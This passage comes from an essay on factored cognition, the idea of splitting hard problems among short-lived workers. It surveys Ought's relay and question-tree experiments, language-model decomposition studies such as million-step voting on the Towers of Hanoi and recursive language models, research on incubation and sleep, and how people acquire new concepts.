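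1. Do hard problems split into pieces that a worker can finish in one episode? Christiano hopes that enough of the important ones do, and Yudkowsky doubts it.
2. Does a break from a problem help because the person's memory changes in the meantime? If the benefit comes only from rest or from dropping a bad approach, a fresh worker may get it for free.
3. Can notes give a reader a concept that the reader couldn't previously express? Byrnes thinks not, unless the reader changes first.
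4. How much of an expert's skill can a model learn from recordings of single days? The more the recordings leave out, the less a developer gains by hiring experts.
5. Can repeated updates build concepts on top of one another when there is no outside score? The compromise depends on this, and Byrnes doubts it.
6. Can an overseer who starts each day afresh still judge what the assistants have learned after many rounds? If not, retraining could make the system more capable while removing the main reason to trust it.
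7. Have AI systems already made discoveries that would take people years of development, and did their weights have to change along the way? *What are the real problems of continual learning?* allows that a model may reach new insights without learning continually, in which case the results of long development would not require the development itself.

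## Experiments that split one problem among many short-lived workers

Christiano and his critics agreed that experiments should determine which problems can be split into short pieces, and Ought began testing this with people in 2018. From September to November, programmers solved puzzles in relay, each working for ten minutes before passing the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

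### Ten minutes each

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both a mathematical idea and a short program. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received only the problem. All the players on a problem shared a document for notes and an editor for code, and the relay ended when someone computed an answer the website accepted. One of these players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes.

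Ought (2018) reports that 98 people signed up and that players took 281 turns on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work, and solved four. That is nearly twelve hours per solution, compared with at most an hour and a half for one person, but the comparison is unfair to the relay. Problems got only seven turns (70 minutes) on average, and 15 got fewer than five, so many chains stopped before a lone programmer would have finished. Nobody timed lone programmers on the same problems, and some of the players couldn't have solved them under any conditions. The organisers concluded only that working in relay was probably less efficient for people who hadn't practised it.

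Some chains went well. In one, three players in a row built on each other's work and solved a puzzle about prize strings. In another, the puzzle still counted as unsolved after 13 turns, but the answer was off by only a hundred-millionth.

The longest chain, which involved 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours, failed because one line of code wrongly set the entry for a number's first digit to "false". The mistake remained to the end because the program had grown too large for anyone to understand in ten minutes. On other problems the notes were the obstacle. One player described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, this player spent the whole turn reading the problem and the notes, so the reading time R equaled the episode length T.

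The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a self-contained task. One puzzle needed a function that quickly checks whether a number is prime, and a programmer can write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Ought also found that it helped when players restated the problem for the next person, listed good next steps and wrote tests for the parts they had finished. A test might have exposed the faulty line in the 41-player chain. But most players needed several attempts to learn that they should help the next person as well as work on the problem themselves.

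A reader of the results suggested that players should occasionally spend a whole turn reorganising the notes. A player who is also expected to write code will read until frustrated, then tidy up a little in whatever time is left. Suppose reading the notes takes eight minutes of a ten-minute turn. Five ordinary turns then produce ten minutes of new work. If the first player instead spends the turn cutting the reading time to four minutes, the other four have six minutes each, or 24 in total. One participant recalled that the players on at least one problem had thought of this themselves and written it in their document, but nobody measured whether it helped.

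The editor also has only ten minutes, so editing has to begin before the notes become too long to work through in one turn. It also takes judgement, because someone who has just arrived can't easily tell whether a list of failed approaches is clutter or the only thing stopping the next five players from repeating them.

### Trees of questions

Ought tried a tree of questions in the same period, in seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up. Participants finished only a few questions, but the organisers felt confident that they would become reliable with more time and practice. The organisers described factored cognition as "neither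 surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and said they had probably not yet reached its hardest part.

By the following year the organisation had changed direction because splitting up any interesting task took an extremely large tree of subtasks, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019). Participants now split up the job of judging someone else's answer. A judge had to decide which of two answers to a question about a music review was honest. The judge could read at most 650 characters and could put up to six questions to two experts who had read the whole review, one of whom was trying to mislead. Each question went to a new judge, who faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

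These trees also became too large. After more than two months, 42 sub-questions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people, one had still not reached a decision. To make the trees finish, the organisers had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore. They also planned to give the same piece of work to several people and let them vote, since one careless mistake could let the dishonest expert win. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

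The organisers had expected good ways of asking questions to emerge as people played, but they didn't. Ought concluded that a few people would have to spend concentrated time on strategies, "not intermittent time here and there". This is a difficulty for factored cognition because, although short-lived workers could perhaps follow a good method, finding one in this case seemed to require people who stayed with the problem.

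In January 2020 Ought reported an experiment in which each participant judged a single step of an argument about a film review. Participants caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed so often about which steps were sound that the method was unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps.

### The textbook test

People who followed this work also discussed a much harder test, in which people who haven't read a textbook, each working for only a short time, would try to solve its hardest exercises. This is a good test because it removes the advantage of hiring experts. Everyone in the relay could already program, whereas these workers would have to develop the missing concepts together or find a way to do without them.

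Nobody seems to have got far with it. Ought's list of its factored cognition work runs to September 2022 and includes no such experiment. By then Ought was applying factored cognition in Elicit, a research assistant built from language models.

Some defenders thought that a failure would prove little. In a discussion under Harth's *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020), one participant suggested that iterated amplification might work even if no group of people could ever pass the test. Another agreed, and didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard exercises "without any additional tricks". This commenter thought Ought had picked challenges whose solution would help make a case for safety, rather than ones where failure would refute the idea.

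Rough arithmetic supports the point about numbers. Suppose a student needs 150 hours of reading and practice to be ready for the last exercises. If splitting the work takes twelve times as long, as it did for the SAT questions, the group needs 1,800 hours, or 10,800 ten-minute turns. That is nearly forty times as many turns as the relay experiment had. Still, if only successes count as evidence, small experiments can support factored cognition but never weaken the case for it. Measuring a trend would be more informative, for example whether doubling the number of workers lets them solve later exercises in the book.

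The commenter's "tricks" were ways to get a larger tree without more people, such as storing what somebody did in one situation and reusing it whenever that situation came up again. Ought had tried this on a very small scale. A person evaluated two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, by answering questions about them, and the software could then evaluate every other expression in the language by reusing the recorded actions. But the person already knew the rules. Storing actions saves people from repeating a step, but someone must still be able to take it the first time.

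### Early experiments with language models

Language models can supply far more workers than any group of volunteers. EleutherAI, a research group, tested the idea on GPT-3, a model that was poor at arithmetic. The task was to evaluate nested expressions from the inside out, for example

$$(9 + (1 - 3) \times 7) \times 6 = (9 + (-2) \times 7) \times 6 = (9 - 14) \times 6 = -30$$

Some prompts contained ten examples with every step written out, and others gave only problems and answers. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66 per cent right when it wrote out the steps and 15 per cent when it answered directly. With three levels, it got 17 per cent right with the steps and under 2 per cent without them. Padding the direct answers with blank tokens, to allow as much computation as the written steps, made them slightly less accurate, so the benefit came from the steps themselves.

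In a branching version, each function called the previous one several times, so the model had to split up each question and combine the answers. Accuracy fell from 22 per cent at one level to 5.7 per cent at two and 0.9 per cent at three. This was still better than answering directly, but the number of places where the model could make a mistake grew exponentially with depth.

EleutherAI also tried word problems with five possible answers, where guessing scores 20 per cent. GPT-3 scored 20.8 per cent without worked steps and 22.5 per cent with them. The worked examples showed the calculation but often left out the reason for choosing it, such as that a question about a journey requires multiplying speed by time. Splitting the arithmetic into steps didn't help because the model couldn't work out which calculation to do.

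Summarising a book is closer to ordinary intellectual work. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 models that could read about 1,500 words at a time. A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised batches of those summaries, and after up to three rounds produced one summary of the whole book. People trained it by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They could work from the lower-level summaries, so they didn't need to read the books. Without the splitting, each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much.

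About 5 per cent of the results were as good as summaries written by people. The rest made sense but often left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best human summary begins with his childhood and marriage, while the model's best begins with his election in 2008. Wu and colleagues gave the model summaries of earlier passages along with each new one, but not of later passages, so a worker summarising chapter two may leave out a small event whose importance only becomes clear in chapter thirty.

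### The arithmetic of a long chain

If every step in a chain has to be right, small error rates add up quickly. A worker who is right 99.9 per cent of the time gets through a thousand steps without a mistake with probability

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

For a million steps, the probability of making no mistakes starts with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. Yet in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model complete more than a million steps without a mistake.

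The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. The leading models of the time, working alone, became unreliable beyond five or six disks, which take only 31 or 63 moves.

Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh copy of the model. The copy saw the overall strategy, the last move and the current position of the disks, and it returned the next move and the new position. Several copies answered the same question, and the system accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. If each copy is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the accepted answer is right with probability

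$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The formula comes from pairing off the possible votes. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image in which each vote goes the other way. The mirror image contains k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times rarer:

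| Lead needed to accept an answer | Chance of a wrong step | 1,000 steps all right | 1,000,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0 |
| Two votes | about 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% |
| Three votes | about 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes only slightly more than three answers per step, because the copies nearly always agree. Less accurate workers need more votes, but the number stays manageable. If each worker is right 90 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of eight gives a 98 per cent chance of completing a million steps correctly.

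Short episodes are an advantage for this kind of work because Meyerson and colleagues count votes together only when the answers match exactly. If one copy makes 10,000 moves before the vote, all 10,000 have to be right for its vote to help. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, by their formula, this costs about 22,000 times as much as voting on every move.

Voting fails when a wrong answer is more popular than the right one. With p at 40 per cent and a single wrong alternative, the right answer wins only 23 per cent of the time if the required lead is three, and less than 2 per cent if it is ten. Shared mistakes among the copies have the same effect. In a trial with 10,000 sampled moves, two separate runs never made an error on the same move, but in the full run a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced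 the problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both tended to come from a copy whose reasoning had gone wrong.

Every prompt included a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, so each copy only had to apply it. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight that produces one. They also tried a more general version in which some copies propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, though multiplication, like the puzzle, already has a well-known method for splitting it up.

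### Models that choose the split themselves

A month later, *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) described a system in which the model decides how to split the problem. The system stores a long text outside the model's input and gives the model little information about it beyond its length. The model writes short programs that search the text, cut it up and send pieces to copies of a model, which can call further copies if the researchers allow more levels.

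The hardest task asked about pairs of entries in a long list. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, far too many to go through in one stretch of reasoning. But a program can have copies of a model label each entry, then compare the labels by ordinary computation. GPT-5, at the time OpenAI's leading model, scored 0.1 out of 100 on this task when it read the list directly. When it ran as a recursive model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its sub-questions, it scored 58 with one level of copies and 76 with three.

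Delegation accounts for only part of that gain. A version that could write programs but couldn't call any copies scored 44. On questions about 1,000 documents, too much text for GPT-5 to take in at once, this version scored 88, and adding one level of copies raised the score only to 91. Copies helped more when nearly every line of the text needed interpreting, raising the score from 36 to 56. More levels didn't always help. On questions about large collections of program code, the score rose from 62 with one level to 66 with two, then fell to 58 with three.

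Models can also learn to delegate by imitation. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained a model with eight billion weights on 1,000 recordings of a much larger model working this way. Its scores on the four main tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent, although the recordings covered subjects unrelated to those tasks. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2 on a similar skill, breaking a question into simpler estimates (for example, "How many cells does a tiny frog have?"). It matched the steps that people chose only 15 per cent of the time.

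*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. The model opens a separate workspace for each sub-problem, has access only to that workspace while working there, and returns only the answer to the workspace above. This is close to weak HCH. It suits sub-problems with short answers better than those where the useful result is a new way of looking at the subject.

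### What the tasks have in common

In the cases that went well, a worker could understand its piece as soon as it received it. A worker that moves one disk needs the rule and the current position, and a worker that labels one line of a list needs the line and the names of the labels. In the bound U ≤ K + L(T), the starting knowledge K already covered nearly everything, and the notes only had to supply a few details.

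People also knew in advance how to split most of the tasks. The researchers supplied the method for the nested arithmetic, the book summaries and the Towers of Hanoi. Recursive language models had to choose their own, which is a real advance, but the methods they needed were searching, sorting and going through a list item by item. These are all common in the public code that such models learn from. For GPT-3's word problems and the relay puzzles, no method was supplied. GPT-3 scored close to chance, and the relay players solved four of 40 puzzles. Today's stronger models would do much better on both, but that would be because each worker knows more at the start.

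None of the machine tasks in these experiments required a worker to learn a new concept. The Towers of Hanoi run is extremely long, but its last move takes no more understanding than its first. The route from arithmetic to Hessian-free optimization has only nine stages, yet someone at the first stage can't understand a description of the ninth. Meyerson and colleagues' result therefore removes one objection to Christiano's scheme, that errors must overwhelm any very long chain of short episodes, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection.

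Voting would also be harder to use on conceptual steps. If most workers lack the concept that a step depends on, the most popular answer will probably be wrong, and adding workers will only make the group more consistent in its mistake. Even when several workers have good ideas, two useful new definitions are unlikely to match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues list inexact matching among the problems they would have to solve before their system could handle insights. They also leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way, or have splits that would take too much computation to find.

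Cheap model copies weaken one defence of factored cognition, that a failure on the textbook test could be due to a shortage of workers. The relay had 281 turns, while the Towers of Hanoi run used more than three million answers. For the textbook test, the copies would have to be of a model that had never learned the subject, such as the one Li and colleagues trained on material up to Grade 5. That model worked alone and received only short explanations. Nobody has yet reported giving a million copies of such a model a textbook, shared notes and the hardest exercises at the end.

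## Incubation and sleep

Players in Ought's relay could not return to a puzzle after a break. Mathematicians often do, and some have reported thinking of the answer while they were busy with something else. If the mind makes progress during such a break, a record of the person's conscious steps won't include it.

The best-known report comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, in *L'Invention Mathématique*. Around 1880 he was studying what he called Fuchsian functions, which keep the same values under a certain family of transformations, much as the sine function does when the angle grows by 360 degrees. He then left Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics during the trip. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realized that his transformations were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.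 He was not aware of having thought about this beforehand. He checked the idea when he returned to Caen, and it was right.

In *The Art of Thought* (1926), Graham Wallas divided creative work into four stages. During preparation, a person investigates the problem from every side. During incubation, they aren't consciously thinking about it. The idea arrives during illumination, and they check it during verification. According to The Marginalian (2013), Wallas relied on his own observations and on what famous inventors and polymaths had written about themselves.

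Such recollections are weak evidence. Poincaré published his more than 25 years after the event, and people rarely write about breaks that produced no ideas. People would also have some ideas away from their desks by chance. Someone who works for six of their sixteen waking hours, and has ideas at the same rate all day, will have more than 60 per cent of them outside working hours. Most importantly, nobody knows whether Poincaré would have seen the connection sooner if he had stayed in Caen. To find out whether breaks help, researchers have to compare people who take a break with people who spend the same amount of time on the problem without one.

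### Four explanations for a useful break

Psychologists have studied such breaks with a puzzle about a necklace. You have four chains of three links each and must join them into a closed loop. Opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3 cents, and you have 15 cents. Most people try to join the chains end to end, which takes four links and costs 20 cents. The answer is to open all three links of one chain, for 6 cents, and use them to join the other three chains, for 9 cents. *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* cites evidence that people who get stuck on this puzzle do better after a break, and describes an experiment by Silveira in which the break lasted four hours.

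One explanation is that the person's mind keeps trying arrangements of links without their noticing. Poincaré believed something like this about his own work. If he was right, a recording of a mathematician's work would jump from her last failed attempt to the right answer, with no steps in between for a model to imitate. A worker whose memory ends with the day would also miss whatever the mind does over the following weeks.

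Another explanation is that the person forgets the wrong approach. While working, they keep coming back to joining the chains end to end, and after a few hours away that idea no longer gets in the way. A fresh worker gets this benefit without needing a break. Suppose one newcomer in five thinks of taking a chain apart, while someone already stuck has a 2 per cent chance of thinking of it each hour. The chance that at least one of ten successive newcomers finds the answer is then 89 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the stuck person after ten more hours.

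A break may also expose the person to a chance cue, such as the sight of a mechanic stripping one broken bicycle to repair three others. A system of short-lived workers can imitate this by giving each worker some unrelated material along with the problem. If one sight in 10,000 contains a useful hint and a person notices fifty a day, a hint will take about 200 days to turn up. Ten thousand workers could look at one sight each in a single day, but each would have to understand the problem well enough to recognise the hint.

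Finally, sleep may reorganise memory by replaying recent experiences and changing how the brain stores them, so that things the person learned separately become connected. A worker who starts every morning with the same memory can't benefit from this. The nearest equivalent in a machine would be training the model between episodes.

### How much breaks help

Sio and Ormerod (2009) pooled 117 studies in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* and found that breaks gave an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations, as Gilhooly reports in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*. A benefit of that size would put the average person who took a break ahead of about 61 per cent of those who didn't. Breaks helped more on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as listing uses for a brick, than on word or picture puzzles. They also helped more when people had worked longer beforehand,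 and less when people spent the break on something demanding. On word puzzles, an easy task during the break worked better than rest.

*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) later analyzed 195 results from 52 studies and found a somewhat larger average benefit of 0.39 standard deviations. However, the benefit did not clearly depend on how demanding the break was.

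Breaks help on average, but these patterns fit more than one explanation. Longer preparation gives unconscious work more material, but it also gives a wrong idea more time to become fixed. An easy task may leave the mind free to work unnoticed, or it may stop people from dwelling on the approach that has already failed. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* (2026) argues for unconscious work, in the form of a hidden, goal-directed search that needs some spare attention. The result from Liu and colleagues counts against that, since a demanding break should then have been less useful. Even Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Creativity*, who argue for unconscious processes, acknowledge that the conditions known to affect incubation don't establish why it helps.

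### Forgetting the wrong idea

Smith and Blankenship (1989), in *Incubation effects*, tested forgetting more directly. They gave people rebuses, picture-word puzzles such as "you just me" for "just between you and me", and attached misleading clues to some of the puzzles. The groups that improved most after a break had also forgotten more of the misleading clues.

In *Old Problems in New Contexts*, Smith and Beda (2019) had students memorise misleading words shown over a photograph of a place, such as an airport, and then try a word puzzle over the same photograph. One puzzle asks for a word that goes with LUCK, BELLY and PIE. The answer is "pot", and the misleading words were "fortune", "fat" and "chart". Students solved 42 per cent of such puzzles in one experiment and 44 per cent in another, compared with about 60 per cent for people who hadn't learned misleading words.

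The students then had a second try at each puzzle, either within seconds or two to three minutes later. When they had to wait, they solved more of the puzzles they had failed the first time, and they solved still more when the second try came with a new photograph. The new photographs contained no obvious hints, and the wait was equally long whether or not the photograph changed, so extra unconscious work can't explain why a new one helped.

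The new photograph had a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation after the delay. Smith and Beda could establish that a new photograph helped more after a delay than immediately only by combining both experiments, with 266 students in all. They had also planted the wrong ideas themselves, so their results show that getting away from a wrong idea can produce an incubation effect, but natural cases may have other causes too, as they accept.

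A newcomer to a problem is better off than these students because they have no misleading words to forget, though the notes they read may supply some. *Individual and Group Performance on Insight Problems* raises a similar concern about groups, which remember more than individuals do and so may hold on to a misleading clue for longer. The players in Ought's relay faced this risk when they opened ten pages of failed attempts. Reading those pages could save them from repeating a mistake, or it could start them thinking along the same lines.

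One remedy is to give the notes to some workers and only the original problem to others, but the workers without notes would lose whatever the earlier ones got right. A person returning from a break may have lost their attachment to the wrong approach while remembering most of what they learned about the problem. Wiping a worker's memory removes both the attachment and the knowledge. If the workers are copies of a single model that all begin with the same wrong idea, the ten newcomers in the earlier example would do no better than one.

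### Looking for unconscious work

In the best-known experiments on unconscious thought, people read about the features of several cars or apartments, then either think about them for a few minutes or do an unrelated task, and then pick one. According to unconscious thought theory, the distracted people should choose better when the choice is complicated.

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the experiment with 399 people under conditions that earlier work suggested were ideal for the effect. They found no advantage for distraction. They also pooled the earlier studies and found that the positive results came from small samples, which are more likely to produce a large difference by luck. They concluded that the claim had no reliable support.

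Other results are less uniform. Gilhooly cites an earlier analysis of 92 decision studies that found a small average benefit. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, tested 822 people on a choice between apartments and found the effect in two of three experiments. But Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, found no significant benefit for medical decisions. In most of the experimental conditions, the evidence favoured distraction having no effect.

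These experiments have limited bearing on Poincaré. If distracted people choose exactly as well as people who deliberate, unconscious thought might be as good as conscious thought, or neither might add anything to a first impression. Choosing an apartment from a list also differs from noticing a connection between two branches of mathematics. The experiments don't rule out unconscious work, but they give little reason to think that a system without it would miss much.

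### What a night's sleep adds

A well-known experiment on sleep uses a tedious task with a hidden shortcut. The digits are 1, 4 and 9. Two equal digits combine to give the same digit, and two different ones give the third. Starting from the left of a string, you combine the first two digits, then combine the result with the next digit, and so on to the end. The string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4 gives these seven results:

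$$1,\ 9,\ 1,\ 4,\ 4,\ 1,\ 9$$

The final 9 is the answer. *Differential Associations of Early- and Late-Night Sleep with Functional Brain States* explains that every string follows a hidden pattern in which the last three results repeat the previous three in reverse order. The second result therefore always matches the last, and anyone who notices this can stop after two steps.

Wagner, Gais and colleagues (2004, *Sleep inspires insight*) trained people on the task and tested them again eight hours later. About 20 per cent of people find the shortcut without sleeping, and a night's sleep roughly tripled that share, according to a review by several researchers who had worked on these studies (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013, *Insights into sleep's role for insight*). Eight hours awake didn't help, by day or by night. People who trained in the morning after a night's sleep and took the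 test immediately did no better either. Sleep evidently helped only when it came after the training.

This result challenges the case for short episodes, but it has proved hard to repeat. In *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* (2023), four of 22 people found the shortcut after a quiet night's sleep, and nobody did after staying awake. If sleep made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9 per cent of the time. The sleepers' success rate of 18 per cent was also about what the original researchers found in people who hadn't slept.

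Sleep didn't help with more familiar puzzles either. In Schönauer and colleagues' *Sleep does not promote solving classical insight problems and magic tricks* (2018), 77 people tried to solve puzzles and work out how magic tricks were done. Some had a three-hour break between attempts, during which they either slept or stayed awake. One puzzle asks for nine dots to be joined with four straight lines. Among people who had failed it earlier, 37 per cent solved it after sleeping, compared with 26 per cent after staying awake. On a puzzle with eight coins, the figures were 21 per cent after sleeping and 42 per cent after staying awake. Sleep had no effect across all the puzzles and tricks combined.

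Whether sleep helps may depend on the type of problem. *Sleep on it, but only if it is difficult* (Sio, Monaghan and Ormerod, 2012) found a benefit only for hard problems. It also raised the possibility that sleep merely protects memories from interference, without reorganising them. *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* (Beijamini, Valentin and colleagues, 2021) found that sleep helped people solve a video game problem, but that reminding them of the game while they slept added no further benefit.

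Two studies of short naps reached conflicting results. *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (Lacaux et al., 2021) used the number task and found that people who spent a minute in N1, the lightest stage of sleep, were 2.7 times as likely to discover the shortcut as people who rested awake. The benefit disappeared if they slept more deeply. *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments* (Löwe et al., 2025) followed nearly the same procedure with 90 people and a visual task, and found a benefit from N2, the next stage, but none from N1. Perhaps the two tasks need different kinds of sleep, or one of the findings may be due to chance.

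### Changing what people dream about

Comparing sleepers with people who stayed awake can't separate the effect of reorganising memories from the other effects of a night's sleep. A better method is to give the same person several unsolved puzzles, each paired with its own sound, and play only some of the sounds while the person sleeps. The amount of rest and time away is then the same for every puzzle. If the person solves more of the puzzles whose sounds were played than of the others, the sleeping brain must have processed those memories in particular.

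Sanders and colleagues tried this in 2019 and found that playing sounds during deep sleep raised the share of puzzles solved the next day from 21 to 32 per cent. Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, played the sounds in REM sleep, the stage known for vivid dreams. They recruited 20 people, most of whom often realised they were dreaming, and asked them to keep working on a puzzle if they heard its sound in a dream. Over 35 nights, the participants solved 42 per cent of the puzzles they had dreamed about and 17 per cent of the rest.

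That large difference may arise because people are more likely to dream about puzzles they have nearly solved. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles' sounds to play, but not which puzzles people dreamed about. In the randomised comparison, participants solved 30 per cent of the puzzles whose sounds they heard and 22 per cent of the others, a much smaller difference that could easily be chance. The twelve participants who did dream more about the puzzles with sounds solved 40 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others, but Konkoly and colleagues decided to analyse this group separately only after the fact.

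Deliberate effort inside a dream didn't appear to help, though the numbers are small. The participants solved one of the nine puzzles they dreamed about while knowing that they were dreaming, and six of the 13 they dreamed about without knowing it. In one failed attempt, a dreamer asked a friend in a car for help with a puzzle, and the friend replied that she didn't know and that it was kind of hard.

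*REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the reorganisation itself. People worked on a riddle before and after a 90-minute break that included REM sleep, only non-REM sleep, or no sleep. The researchers mapped which ideas each person connected with the riddle. After REM sleep, people had weaker links to strong but irrelevant ideas and new links between distant ones, but they were no more likely to solve the riddle. Weakening the irrelevant links resembles forgetting a wrong approach, which a worker starting fresh doesn't need to do. If someone showed that the new links lead to solutions, missing them would be a real loss for a worker who never sleeps on a problem.

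### From one night to ten years

The breaks in these experiments lasted from a couple of minutes to a night, and the problems needed no new concepts. For example, anyone who knows the words "luck", "belly" and "pie" can recognise "pot" as the answer immediately. Nothing in this research resembles the years that Einstein and Darwin spent on their theories.

A person sleeps about 3,650 nights in ten years. If sleep produced a few useful connections each night, and each night's connections built on the last, the total effect could be large even though the effect of one night is hard to detect in a study of 20 people. The connections might just as well fade within a week. No experiment has followed a person's work on one hard problem long enough to show which happens.

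Researchers could start with a smaller comparison that none of these studies made. One group would return to a problem the next morning, a second group, new to the problem, would get the first group's notes, and a third, also new, would get only the problem. If the third group did best, the main benefit of a break would be freedom from the wrong approach. If the returning group did best, even against newcomers with excellent notes, its members would have retained something useful that the notes left out. A fourth group would have to continue without a break to help show whether this advantage developed overnight or was already there the evening before.

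Poincaré's case suggests that the break may matter less than the knowledge a person brings to it. He already knew the transformations of non-Euclidean geometry when he boarded the omnibus, and he had been working with those of the Fuchsian functions until he left Caen. Someone with only one day to work might have seen the match if shown the two sets of formulas side by side, provided they knew both subjects, but they could not have seen it without knowing non-Euclidean geometry, however long the break.

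## How people acquire new concepts

Poincaré already had both concepts he connected as he stepped onto the omnibus. Someone who lacks a concept has to acquire it first, and many psychologists think this differs from learning a fact. Shtulman (2014), in *Science v. Intuition*, illustrates the difference with two discoveries in astronomy. Anyone who knew what a planet was could understand the discovery of Neptune, which added one more to the list. The discovery that the planets go round the sun was harder to understand, because people had to start counting the earth as a planet and stop counting the sun and the moon.

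How people acquire concepts matters for Christiano's scheme because workers read notes using the concepts they already have. If people acquire concepts by adding many small pieces, a series of workers might add the pieces one day at a time. But if a group of concepts has to change together in one person's mind, a worker who is halfway through the change by evening takes that progress with them when they leave.

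### From a flat earth to a round one

Most people go through one such change as children. A young child sees that the ground is flat and that things fall unless something holds them up, and then hears from adults that the earth is round. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, interviewed elementary-school children to find out how they understood this. A child can answer "round" from memory, so the interviewers also asked questions that a memorised answer doesn't cover, such as where you would end up if you walked in a straight line for many days.

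Some children had combined the two ideas into a model that nobody taught them. In one such model, the earth is a hollow ball and people live on flat ground inside it. In another, the earth is a flattened ball, so there is a level place to stand. Both models let a child agree that the earth is round and still believe that the ground is flat. Vosniadou and Brewer concluded that children understand the sphere only after they reinterpret the assumptions behind their first model.

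The adults' statement was true and brief, and the children could repeat it, but some of them understood it as a description of a different earth. A short-lived worker who lacks a concept might misread a correct note in the same way, and whoever wrote it would no longer be there to notice.

Other researchers doubt that the children had such models. *Children's understanding of the earth's shape* (Kampeza and Ravanis, 2012) describes a rival "fragmentation" account, in which young children have separate pieces of knowledge instead of one coherent picture. *Is the world round or flat* reports a study in which 59 children aged six to eight answered multiple-choice questions and chose from a range of solid models. Even the youngest preferred the scientific answers. This suggests that some children invented the hollow earth during the interview to make sense of the questions. It doesn't show that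 the 59 children understood the spherical earth, because recognising a globe is easier than explaining why nobody falls off it.

### Learning the words before the numbers

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, has the most detailed account of how a person could acquire a concept they previously had no way to express. Her main example is counting, which she describes in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011). Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite "one, two, three, four" and go through the motions of counting, but at first the words only have an order, like the letters of the alphabet. Children need another year and a half to two years to learn how counting gives the number of things.

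Then the child learns that "one" means a single thing, while every other number word still means something like "some". If you ask her for five toys, she gives you a handful. Seven to nine months later she learns "two", and after that "three" and "four", one at a time.

A child can't work out the concept of seven from the abilities she was born with. She can keep track of individual objects, but only three or four at a time. She can also sense larger amounts, but too roughly to distinguish ten from eleven. The grammar she is learning doesn't give her the concept either, because it only distinguishes one dog from more than one.

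In Carey's account, the child eventually notices that two things she knows have the same structure. Moving one word along the list from "one" to "four" goes with adding one object to the set. She then generalises:

$$\text{if a word means } n, \text{ the next word means } n + 1$$

This gives meaning to "five", "six" and "seven" together, and to every number word she learns later. Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The learner first acquires a set of symbols, which Carey calls placeholders, that are connected only to one another. The learner then gives them meaning through analogies, thought experiments and generalisation.

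Placeholders are easy to write down, but the reader still has to supply their meaning. A list of number words fits on a card, and a worker could pass on a formula in the same way. Zeng and colleagues' models had the digit zero as a placeholder before they learned it as a number. Carey (2004) points out in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* that mathematicians also began with only the positive whole numbers and later extended the concept to zero, fractions, negative numbers and numbers such as pi.

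A definition doesn't always help someone learn a concept, as Carey's example of density shows. Many children have a single idea of heaviness that combines weight and density. They will say that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing because it doesn't feel heavy. If such a child is told that density equals weight divided by volume, they can learn only the form of the equation, not what its terms mean.

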